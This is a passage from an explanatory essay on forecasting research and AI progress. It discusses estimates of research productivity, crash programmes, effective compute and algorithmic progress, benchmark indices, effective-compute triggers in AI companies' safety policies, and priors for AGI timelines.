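They also looked at total factor productivity across the whole US economy, which is the output it gets from a given amount of labour, capital and other inputs. Between 1948 and 2014, this productivity grew by 1.4% a year while research effort grew by about 5% a year. Assuming that λ is 1, they put β at about 3.1. Each doubling of productivity would then take nearly nine times as much research as the previous one.

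That is far more than 15%, but it doesn't show that economists' ideas run out faster than chip designers'. Doubling the productivity of an entire economy is a much bigger step than doubling the number of transistors on a chip, and β depends on how one measures a step. Erdil and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether the equation should use a measure of technology itself, its logarithm or its exponential. They suggest using whichever version grows exponentially when effort does.

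Case studies may be unrepresentative, so Bloom and colleagues also studied publicly traded US companies, using growth in sales, staff, market value and revenue per worker as crude measures of innovation. For most companies, sales growth per researcher fell from one decade to the next. What's New Under the Sun describes a replication by Boeing and Hünermund, who found a similar decline in Germany and a steeper one in China. Miyagawa and Ishikawa found that research productivity in Japanese manufacturing rose in some industries between 1996 and 2015 and fell in others, with an overall decline that was not statistically significant.

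A master's thesis by Tamay Besiroglu (2020) did the same for machine learning. He counted the authors who published in each area and compared their number with progress on standard tests, including 56 measures for computer vision. The number of researchers rose about tenfold, but progress did not visibly accelerate. The tests themselves may partly explain this, since accuracy can't go above 100% and the last few errors may be the hardest to remove.

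### Objections to the measure of progress

Critics often complain that Bloom and colleagues counted all the research but only some of its results. A crop that resists pests may save a farmer money on pesticides without yielding more, and a crop that resists drought shows no benefit in a wet year. If more of the research now goes into such traits, research on yields may be as productive as ever.

Research has surely shifted toward other goals to some degree. What's New Under the Sun calculates how large that shift would have to be if research were still as productive as it used to be. For corn research to be as productive as in the 1970s, the share aimed at yields would have to have fallen by 83 to 95%. In chips, the share aimed at packing in more transistors would have to have dropped from 100% to about 5%. Changes that large are hard to believe, though smaller ones could have made the decline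 in productivity look worse than it was.

A more basic objection is that there was no reason to expect a constant number of researchers to produce constant percentage growth. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on a draft of the paper, questions this benchmark. What's New Under the Sun gives the example of cooks who each invent one recipe a year. One cook's yearly recipe adds 10% to a book of 10 recipes but only 1% to a book of 100, even though it takes the same work to invent. This is the case where β is 1 in the equation.

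Growth economists had a reason for their benchmark, though. Many of their models assume that a fixed amount of real research resources produces a fixed number of ideas. Those resources include computers, instruments and existing knowledge as well as people, and the tools and knowledge improve as the economy grows. Under plausible assumptions, the same number of researchers with ever better tools could keep percentage growth constant. Bloom and colleagues tested that prediction and found that it did not hold.

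For forecasting, much of this argument is about terminology. A cook who needs 90 more recipes needs 90 more years of work, whether or not recipes have become "harder to find". Forecasters can go wrong if they extrapolate a steady percentage trend without asking whether the research staff behind it will keep growing. Critics and defenders agree on this.

### Why λ is so hard to estimate

The chip figures are consistent with very different values of λ. If λ is 1, 18 times as many researchers should have made progress 18 times as fast. Since the rate of progress stayed the same, ideas must have become 18 times harder to find. If λ is 0.5, the extra researchers should have made progress only about four times as fast, so ideas became about four times harder to find. If λ is 0, the extra researchers contributed nothing and ideas did not get harder to find.

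When the technology and the research staff both grow at steady rates, the equation requires that

$$\lambda\,g_L=\beta\,g_A,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{g_A}{g_L},$$

where g_A and g_L are the two growth rates. Such data reveal the ratio of λ to β, which economists call the returns to research, but neither number separately. This is the trap that Sahal described for the experience curve, with research staff in place of production.

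Erdil and colleagues could not estimate λ precisely when they reanalysed US productivity data, because productivity and the number of researchers were so closely correlated (0.974). By their rule of thumb, that correlation makes 67 years of data equivalent to about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. Their best estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, which is compatible with values of both 0 and 2.

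Erdil and colleagues could not statistically reject that λ is 0, and concluded that the data give only weak evidence that the measured research affects productivity at all. That is a serious criticism of the statistics, but it isn't evidence that research has no effect. Hardly anyone would expect US productivity to keep growing for long if all the researchers stopped working. Most people who think λ is positive think so for reasons like that, not because of the productivity data. Erdil and colleagues accept that if λ is clearly above 0, the estimated ratio and the finding that ideas get harder to find should both hold up. Their own estimate of the ratio is about 0.25, close to the published figure of 0.32.

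The ratio is enough to predict progress if staffing keeps growing at its old rate, but not to predict how progress would respond to a hiring boom. Suppose the chip industry had doubled its research staff overnight and then gone back to its usual growth of roughly 7% a year. In the very long run, the industry would end up about ten years ahead of its old schedule whatever λ is. After ten years, though, it would be about six years ahead if λ is 1 and only 1.4 years ahead if λ is 0.2.

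Other researchers have tried to estimate λ directly, often by comparing research effort with patents across countries. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that found strongly diminishing returns to extra effort. The average estimate of λ was about 0.2, though the earlier results varied a good deal. Quadrupling a field's staff would speed it up by about a third if λ is 0.2, and would double its speed if λ is 0.5.

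For researcher-years, 0.2 may be too low. Estimates in the meta-analysis were higher when studies measured effort in labour. Random errors in measuring effort also tend to pull estimates towards zero, and patents are an unreliable measure of either effort or results because changes in patent law can alter their number even when research does not change. However, the meta-analysis also found some evidence that journals publish certain results more readily than others. λ is therefore very uncertain. A team that grows 16-fold works 1.7 times as fast if λ is 0.2 and 9 times as fast if it is 0.8.

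Forecasting models still have to choose a value for λ. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 0.4 for software research when it calculates one parameter and 0.14 when it calculates another, perhaps by mistake. It starts from the ratio of λ to the measure of how fast ideas get harder to find, because the most reliable evidence is about that ratio. The ratio is about 1.25 for software, but working out the two values separately requires an assumption.

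### Crash programmes and late staffing

Managers face the same question on a smaller scale when they decide how much to pay for finishing early. For a team of constant size, the equation implies that halving the time multiplies the total researcher-years by

$$2^{\,1/\lambda-1}.$$

If λ is 0.5, finishing in half the time takes twice as much work in total, and if λ is 0.2, it takes 16 times as much. We can therefore estimate λ if we know how much the total work increases when a schedule is shortened.

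ERDA's fusion plan allows a rough calculation of this kind. The maximum-effort path would have taken about 12 years from fiscal year 1978 and cost 36% more than the accelerated path, which would have taken perhaps 15 years. That corresponds to a λ of about 0.4. But the accelerated path was slightly cheaper than the two slower ones, because they had to cover running costs for longer. No value of λ up to 1 can explain that difference. The figures are also planners' estimates that were never tested.

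Software engineers have studied the trade-off with data from finished projects. Barry Boehm based his COCOMO model (1981) on 63 of them, together with expert judgement. In the model, finishing in 75% of the normal time takes 23% more effort, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.6. Taking 60% longer than normal also raises the effort, by 10%. Boehm thought that hardly any project could finish in less than 75% of its normal time, however much effort was added, so below that point λ is in effect zero. In Lawrence Putnam's 1978 model, shortening the schedule raises effort much more steeply. Effort is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the schedule's length, so halving the schedule takes 16 times the effort, which corresponds to a λ of 0.2.

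Most of these software projects built things that their developers basically knew how to build. Hurrying research also adds effort because people start work before they know whether it will be needed. Suppose there are three ways to solve a problem, each with a 50% chance of working, and each takes 50 people two years to try. A group that tries them one after another can stop as soon as one works, so on average it uses 175 researcher-years over 3.5 years. A group that tries all three at once uses 300 researcher-years and finishes in two years. Both have the same chance of success. The faster group uses 71% more researcher-years because it can't learn from early results. This trade-off corresponds to a λ of about 0.5, even though nobody has duplicated anyone's work or worked badly.

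The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, used extra effort to save time. Nobody knew in 1942 which route would work first, so the project developed several methods of enriching uranium at once and also built reactors to make plutonium. Its success shows that a crash programme can be very fast, but it is little evidence of how much effort a slower programme would have saved.

The timing of recruitment also matters. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers have to learn the work, and teaching them takes time from the people already doing it. Communication also takes more effort, since a team of 10 has 45 pairs of people who may need to talk to each other and a team of 20 has 190.

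A small example shows when Brooks's law holds. Suppose five people join a team of ten programmers. For the first two months the newcomers contribute nothing and each takes up half of one programmer's time, so the team does 15 person-months of work instead of 20. A project that had two months left will now take about 2.3, and one that had six months left will take five. In this example, the new staff help only if more than three months of work remained. Brooks himself called his law an outrageous oversimplification. In Tarek Abdel-Hamid's simulations (1989), adding people to a late project always made it more expensive but did not always make it later.

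Jones's equation has no training period, so it overstates what a sudden hiring boom achieves at first. This delay may last years, since it takes that long to train a scientist. Forecasters looking twenty years ahead can mostly ignore it, but not the duplication and waiting that λ measures, which persist.

### What counts as a researcher

Everything so far has treated L as a headcount, but researchers differ. When a field grows tenfold in a decade, the new recruits may be less able or less suited to the work than the earlier ones. The headcount then rises faster than the amount of research done. An analyst who ignores this will mistake the drop in average ability or fit for ideas becoming harder to find, or for a low λ.

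Dividing spending by wages corrects for some of this, because abler researchers tend to be paid more. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues used the average earnings of men with at least four years of college as the wage. But Erdil and colleagues note that a college graduate in 1949 was very different from one in 2015. A big enough programme also drives up wages in its own field, so doubling its budget buys less than twice the research.

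Ideas from other fields are a bigger problem. In 2020, the open-source chess program Stockfish suddenly improved a great deal after its developers adopted a type of neural network that a programmer had invented for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Measuring effort in computer chess by counting chess programmers would leave out the work behind that idea, as well as the much larger body of research on neural networks in general.

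Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of artificial light, which has a very long record, but gave up because they could not construct a series that captured all the relevant research. Cheaper light came from better generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs. They published the cases in which they were most confident about the match between effort and results. That was sensible, but it means the evidence comes from fields where borrowed ideas are easiest to ignore.

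A broader count is not always better, since a count of everyone working on game-playing programs includes many people whose work never helped chess. The choice of count also changes the result, because a young field starts small and its staff can grow much faster than the wider research around it. For corn, with λ set to 1, the broad count gives a β about 40% lower than the narrow one. Alexey Guzey and his co-authors (2021) argued that Bloom and colleagues' results change under other reasonable choices of input, especially for chips. Erdil and colleagues think the weak statistical link between research and productivity strengthens this criticism.

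If a field borrows most of its ideas, its progress would depend mostly on research elsewhere, and its own researcher-years may predict very little. If research elsewhere grows steadily, calendar years may predict progress just as well as a count of the field's own staff. A forecaster might then see a λ near zero and conclude that researchers don't matter, even though the field's progress depends on researchers in other fields. Borrowing also limits what a crash programme can achieve. A government can quickly double the staff of one laboratory, but doubling the staff of every field that laboratory borrows from would take far longer.

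Output can be hard to measure too. Economists calculate total factor productivity from other statistics because they can't observe it directly, and it can change for reasons unrelated to technology. In the United States it fell between 1976 and 1983, although technical knowledge presumably did not decline. For China after 1978, one set of estimates shows productivity growing by 3.6% a year and another shows hardly any growth, mainly because they use different figures for how much the country produced. Dividing progress by the number of researchers carries these errors into the result.

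Researchers also need equipment. In some fields this is a minor expense, but machine learning researchers can hardly test anything without computers. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) therefore gives the equation separate terms for scientists and computing power. Using data from two computer-vision tasks, it estimates that a firm making the best use of its money would spend between 29 and 44% of its research budget on computing, a far larger share than most other kinds of research spend on equipment. The exact share may not apply elsewhere, because the data cover a small part of AI research and only published models that reported enough detail.

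Suppose computing accounts for a third of the research budget. Doubling the computing power available to a fixed staff then does as much as hiring 41% more people with the same computers. A researcher-year with today's hardware therefore produces more research than one in 2012, and counting them equally understates how much effort has grown. Whitfill and colleagues go further and replace the number of researchers in their model of AI progress with the computing power used for experiments. They assume that computing power, not labour, limits progress in algorithms. If they are right, a laboratory that doubled its staff without buying more computers would hardly speed up, whereas with computing at a third of the budget, its combined research input would rise by 59%.

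## Compute and effective compute

Most recent AI forecasts count computer operations instead of people, partly because computing has grown much faster than staff. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, cite an estimate that the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Computing is also easier to count from outside a company. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, but those totals include people who don't do research.

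Compute is attractive as a measure mainly because performance depends on it more regularly than on researcher-years. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI showed that a language model's errors in predicting text fall along a smooth curve as training compute grows over several orders of magnitude.

### Definitions and an example

Training a language model takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP) of physical compute, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

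Developers also learn to get the same performance from fewer operations, and the algorithmic multiplier measures this saving. Suppose that reaching some level of performance took C₀ FLOP with the algorithms of a base year, and takes C_t with those of year t. For a training run of C FLOP in year t,

$$A(t)=\frac{C_0}{C_t},\qquad \text{effective compute}=A(t)\times C.$$

If a job that took 10^24 FLOP in 2020 takes 10^22 in 2026, the multiplier is 100. A training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2026 then has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP in 2020 terms, because matching it with 2020 algorithms would have taken 100 times as many operations.

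Compute figures usually describe a single training run, not a cumulative total like researcher-years. A thousand runs of 10^25 FLOP do not produce a model as good as one run of 10^28. Forecasters therefore express the remaining distance as a ratio, the compute required divided by the compute used in the largest run so far.

Suppose that ratio is a thousand. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and the multiplier grows threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold, and the wait is

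$$T=\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 12}\approx 2.8\ \text{years}.$$

If growth in physical compute falls to twofold a year, effective compute grows sixfold a year and the wait lengthens to 3.9 years. If physical compute stops growing, better algorithms alone would close the gap in 6.3 years.

Fourfold growth is realistic for the past, since training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. But neither factor can grow forever. In Epoch AI's interactive model, the size of the world economy eventually limits spending on training, and the multiplier has a median ceiling about five orders of magnitude above the 2023 level, based on a poll of Epoch AI's own staff.

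### How researchers measure the multiplier

The simplest method is to fix a level of performance and see how much computing it takes at different dates. Hernandez and Brown used the score of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network whose top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images. They then counted the training operations that newer networks needed to match that score. EfficientNet, a 2019 network, needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

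Most of that gain came from faster learning. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. However, the result depends on some small choices. Hernandez and Brown adjusted the training schedule of the newer networks, which often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold. AlexNet had also nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and stopping there would have reduced the measured gain to 30-fold.

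Hernandez and Brown combined the two trends into an early estimate of effective compute. By 2018, algorithms had improved 25-fold by their measure and physical compute had grown 300,000-fold, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They considered this calculation more speculative than the rest of their work because it applied a result about recognising images to AI in general.

Researchers can't easily repeat this experiment for large language models, because training them is so expensive. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used published results instead. They started from a standard formula for a model's error in predicting text:

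$$L=E+\frac{a}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{D^{\gamma}}.$$

E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. They then assumed that each parameter and each token became more useful every year, at constant rates n and d. After t years, N parameters do the work of Ne^(nt), and D tokens do the work of De^(dt). Since physical compute C is about 6ND, effective compute is

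$$6\,(Ne^{nt})(De^{dt})=C\,e^{(n+d)t}.$$

The multiplier therefore doubles every ln 2/(n + d) years. Ho and Besiroglu's team fitted the rates to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and got a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% range 4.5 to 14.3), or a 2.7-fold gain each year. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) had earlier found a similar doubling time for image recognition, about nine months.

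Extrapolating the language-model trend over 2014 to 2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, which would bring the total growth in effective compute to about 22 billion-fold. Nobody has directly observed an algorithmic gain that large. No pair of models in the data differed by even 10,000-fold, and the 2024 study warns against relying on the extrapolation.

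Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a capability score that combines 38 tests. They first compared models of different sizes within the same family, which share the same algorithms, to see how much extra compute raises the score. On average, the score rose by 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models, the part of the score that compute could not explain rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold. Separate estimates from the three model families were 4-, 5- and 20-fold, and the full uncertainty range is 1- to 50-fold.

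Other recent estimates are even further apart. In Epoch AI's February 2026 newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, now guesses that the gain is 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts it at about 60-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from small experiments and got 2.1-fold. A follow-up to that work, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, puts the gain at 1.6-fold when the data and model size stay the same.

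The table shows how long a thousandfold gap would take to close at each rate if physical compute grew fourfold a year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* | Same data and model size | 1.6 | 3.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction | 2.7 | 2.9 |
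| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Score from 38 tests | 6 | 2.2 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, all training | 10 | 1.9 |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models | 60 | 1.3 |

The dates differ less than the rates because much of the growth in effective compute comes from physical compute. The disagreement over rates matters more for requirements set several years ago. From 2020 to 2026, algorithms would have improved about 730-fold at a rate of threefold a year, and a million-fold at tenfold a year. Two forecasters who agreed on a requirement in 2020 FLOP would now disagree by a factor of about 1,400 on how much of it was left.

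*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources whose halving times all fall between six and eight months. One is the statistical fit to text prediction, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is inferred from the prices of open models. These do not measure the same thing and may well agree by chance, so their agreement is not a strong reason to settle on the middle of the table.

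### An input inferred from an output

Researchers infer the algorithmic multiplier from model performance. When a model performs better than they would expect from its physical compute, they attribute the difference to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* compares this to total factor productivity, which economists calculate as the growth that measured inputs don't explain. Effective compute is therefore partly a measure of results, so it is partly circular to say that a model performs well because it has a lot of effective compute.

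Errors in either measurement also end up in the multiplier. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so researchers estimate it. Researchers can also mistake gains from training aimed at specific tests for a better algorithm. The resulting estimates are sometimes absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or about 240 million.

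A bigger problem for replacing calendar years with effort is that, in the formula Ho and Besiroglu's team used, algorithms improve by a fixed percentage each year no matter how many people or computers work on them. If a forecaster multiplies physical compute by this trend, half of the forecast still depends on calendar time. Sahal's equivalence makes the trend hard to test, since better algorithms and larger training runs arrived together and their effects are difficult to separate in the data.

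A forecaster could instead make the multiplier depend on research effort, as in Jones's equation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that research inputs and algorithmic efficiency both grow about threefold a year, which implies that doubling the inputs eventually doubles efficiency. If efficiency instead grew tenfold a year, doubling the inputs would more than quadruple it. Uncertainty about the multiplier therefore makes any estimate of what more research would achieve uncertain too.

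Algorithmic progress should still be counted. The small open model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, yet it does far better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. A forecaster who counted only physical operations would have expected no improvement. Epoch AI calculates that the comparison implies an algorithmic gain of two- to fivefold a year. Epoch AI's newsletter concedes that the evidence is poor but argues that "several times a year" is still a fair summary because quite different methods support it.

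### Gains that depend on scale

The definition of effective compute assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the individual changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains.

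Switching from the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced computing by more as the target got harder. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated that gap to the training runs of 2023 and estimated that the switch would cut the computing needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training text would cut it by another factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted by 2.6. Together, these changes would cut computing by a factor of about 3,400, and the first two account for 88% of that reduction on a logarithmic scale.

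Suppose the old design's avoidable error falls in proportion to C^(−p) and the new design's in proportion to C^(−q), with q larger than p. To match a new model trained with C operations, the old design needs computing in proportion to C^(q/p). The multiplier is the ratio of the two, so

$$A\propto C^{\,q/p-1}.$$

If q is 35% larger than p, each fourfold increase in physical compute raises the multiplier by a factor of about 1.6. A company that scaled up fourfold every year would seem to improve its algorithms by about 60% a year without inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues get almost the same figure, 63%, when they compare a series of ever larger modern transformers with LSTMs. When they compare the same series with ordinary transformers, the modern ones are twice as efficient at every size, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

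This changes the effect of a slowdown in compute growth. In the earlier example, the multiplier grew threefold a year while physical compute grew fourfold. The table compares the original assumption, that none of the threefold gain came from scaling up, with the opposite extreme, that all of it did.

| Yearly growth in physical compute | Wait if algorithms improve regardless | Wait if the gains depend entirely on scale |
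|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 2.8 years | 2.8 years |
| Twofold | 3.9 years | 5.6 years |
| None | 6.3 years | Never |

Past data would fit both columns, because physical compute has grown so steadily.

The truth probably lies between the two. The evidence for scale dependence comes mostly from one set of experiments with very small models. According to Epoch AI, the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP, so applying the result to 2023 means extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also contains a possible reply, which is that companies may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they were planning to scale up. If computing became scarce, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that work well with less of it.

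The problem may also be smaller for forecasts that start after the transformer was introduced. Gundlach and colleagues found that old and new transformers improve with scale at nearly the same rate, and Whitfill and colleagues found much the same for two recent model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. But the 2025 score from 38 tests rose more slowly with compute in Llama 3.1 than in the two earlier Llama families, and nobody knows why. The difference may mean little, since each family has only four models. A base year of 2020 still avoids the largest known case of scale dependence.

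### Data, later training and computation in use

After a language model's initial training on text, called pre-training, developers train it further, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Many recent gains come from this later stage. Epoch AI's newsletter cites an estimate that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved results on some tests about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. But companies publish so little about later training that nobody has a reliable trend for it.

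Reasoning models also use much more compute to answer each question, which training compute doesn't include. If a model scores higher because it runs for longer, a measure of effective compute based on that score will count the extra operations as a better algorithm. A forecaster might then predict a capability correctly but be badly wrong about what it costs to use.

GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, yet it scored 2.65 on the 38-test scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5. At the average slope of 0.168, that gap corresponds to a 28-fold increase in effective compute. Because physical compute fell, the multiplier must have risen more than 28-fold, through some mixture of later training, better data and longer thinking. We can't tell from this figure how much each contributed.

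Better data may account for much of the apparent progress in algorithms. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that it accounts for most of that progress, since developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered and often artificial text. The 2024 study could not separate the effects of better data from those of better use of the same data. For a forecaster, the distinction matters only if data and the methods for using it will improve at different rates. They might, because bad text can only be filtered out once, while companies can keep paying for new training exercises.

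Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, causes a worse distortion. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's training, so the measured gain is more than 30-fold, even though the larger model had to be trained first. MIRI's estimate of 60-fold a year describes how quickly later models catch up with a level that someone has already reached, so it is a poor guide to when anyone will reach a new one.

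Hernandez and Brown thought their method could also underestimate progress, because it starts counting when a capability first appears and so misses the ideas that made it practical. They suggest that scaling up an earlier game-playing system to the level of AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, could easily have taken a thousand times more computing than AlphaGo did. If they are right, progress towards a new capability may be faster than the later decline in the computing it requires, and this bias would not predictably cancel the opposite one.

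Even physical compute is an incomplete measure of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, while the other 90% went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. A forecast based on the largest training run leaves out most of this work.

### Benchmark indices and other rivals

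One could avoid the multiplier by measuring capability itself. The difficulty is that AI models soon get nearly every question right on any one test, and old and new models have often taken different tests. The 38-test scale solves this by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together. If c is a model's capability and d is a test's difficulty, the predicted score is

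$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(c-d)}},$$

where s describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when c equals d. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared through other models that link their tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models and found that the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year.

The method needs no information about training compute, so company secrecy matters less. It also assumes nothing about how progress depends on time, so it can show a change of pace. The fitted trend nearly doubled in speed in 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points a year. But in simulated data without any acceleration, the same procedure reported an acceleration 38% of the time.

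Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering alone, Claude led by 167 to 164. A single score doesn't show such differences, and it also depends on which tests exist. Splitting one test into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without any change in the models.

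A more basic limitation for forecasting effort is that the index measures only results. Even if we know that a capability is 30 points away, we can't tell from the index how much effort it will take to get there. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that the index rises by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, or 15 points for each tenfold increase. Thirty points would then take a hundred times as much effective compute. That slope comes from comparing different models, so if the models with more compute also had better algorithms, it overstates the effect of compute alone. The index works better as a check on effective compute than as a replacement for it.

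Technological distance could also be measured in money. In a public competition to train an image-recognition network to a set accuracy, entrants reduced the cost from $2,323 to $12.60 within about a year. This 184-fold fall came from better algorithms, cheaper hardware, lower cloud prices and fuller use of the machines. The figure would be useful to someone setting a budget, but it can't show which of the four trends will continue.

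Hernandez and Brown recommend keeping the whole curve of performance against compute when a single ratio stops making sense. Gundlach and colleagues similarly treat the multiplier as a function of scale and insist on naming the algorithm they compare against. Forecasters who use "effective compute" could also give the base year, the performance measure and the size of training run at which they measured the multiplier, because a forecast without these details is hard to check later.

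### Effective compute in company safety frameworks

AI companies have used effective compute to decide when to test their models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, later that year, called for them after every doubling, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, in 2024, set a goal of testing after every sixfold increase. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, these intervals last about seven, three and nine months, respectively.

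A rule that schedules tests by growth in effective compute brings the next test forward when development speeds up, which a fixed date would not do. But the company has to estimate that growth itself. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress implies that a fourfold increase in effective compute could take anywhere from three to eight months, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether a test was late.

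By 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needed a comprehensive one. A model needed the comprehensive assessment if automated tests showed it to be notably more capable than its predecessor, which Anthropic defined as at least a fourfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic was thus measuring performance first and then converting it into compute. Six months of accumulated improvements in later training could also trigger the comprehensive assessment, which partly made up for effective compute's weakness in measuring those improvements.

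Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The first version had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The current version, 3.4, took effect in July (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026). Its main parts are a safety roadmap and a system of risk reports, with sections on the reports' timing, contents and external review.

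The European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is set in physical compute, which a regulator can check against hardware records without estimating a multiplier for algorithmic progress. But as algorithms improve, models trained below a fixed threshold become more capable. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, then four years after the threshold was set, a training run just below it will achieve what would originally have taken 81 times as much compute.

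## Estimating the effort an unbuilt capability needs

Developers can measure the compute used in a training run, but not how much a capability will need before it exists. A forecaster therefore has to spread probability over many possible requirements and justify that spread. Two researchers at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, made detailed attempts in 2020 and 2021. Tom Davidson started from the fact that decades of research had not produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. Ajeya Cotra started from the amount of computation in brains. Davidson's median date fell after 2100 and Cotra's around 2050, both of which now look late.

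### Reasoning from failure so far

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year AI research began as a field. Once a year, this person hears only how many people work on AI, how much compute they use and whether they have built AGI. Davidson asked how likely this person should think AGI is by the end of 2036, given that nobody had built it by the end of 2020.

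One old answer comes from Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen N days in a row. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and took every value of that chance to be equally likely at the start. The probability of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), as if we had seen one extra success and one extra failure before we began to count. For AGI, the 64 years to 2020 were all failures, so the chance of success in the next year is 1/66. The chance that the next 16 years all fail is

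$$\frac{65}{66}\times\frac{66}{67}\times\dots\times\frac{80}{81}=\frac{65}{81},$$

which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036.

Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule, applied in 1956, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the field's first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. The first-year estimate is too high, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The estimates also depend on the length of a trial. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%, although nothing about AI has changed.

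His remedy was to choose the chance of success on the first trial, the first-trial probability, instead of accepting Laplace's one half. If that chance is 1/N, the chance on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n). The fractions cancel as before, and the probability of at least one success in the next m trials is

$$\frac{m}{(N-1)+n+m}.$$

Davidson's central choice was 1/300. With 64 failed years and 16 to come, the probability is 16/(299 + 64 + 16), or about 4%.

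A first-trial probability of 1/300 means a 50% chance of success within the first 299 years of research, and a 25% chance within the first 100. Davidson chose it after looking at several groups of past cases. Eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build took a median of 75 years, but he had listed only successes, so he lowered the odds. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved in any given year. He also reasoned that AGI must be less likely to arrive in a given year than at least one invention of any kind that transforms work, and there have been very few of those. He considered all of these arguments fairly weak and favoured a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, which puts the chance of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 9%.

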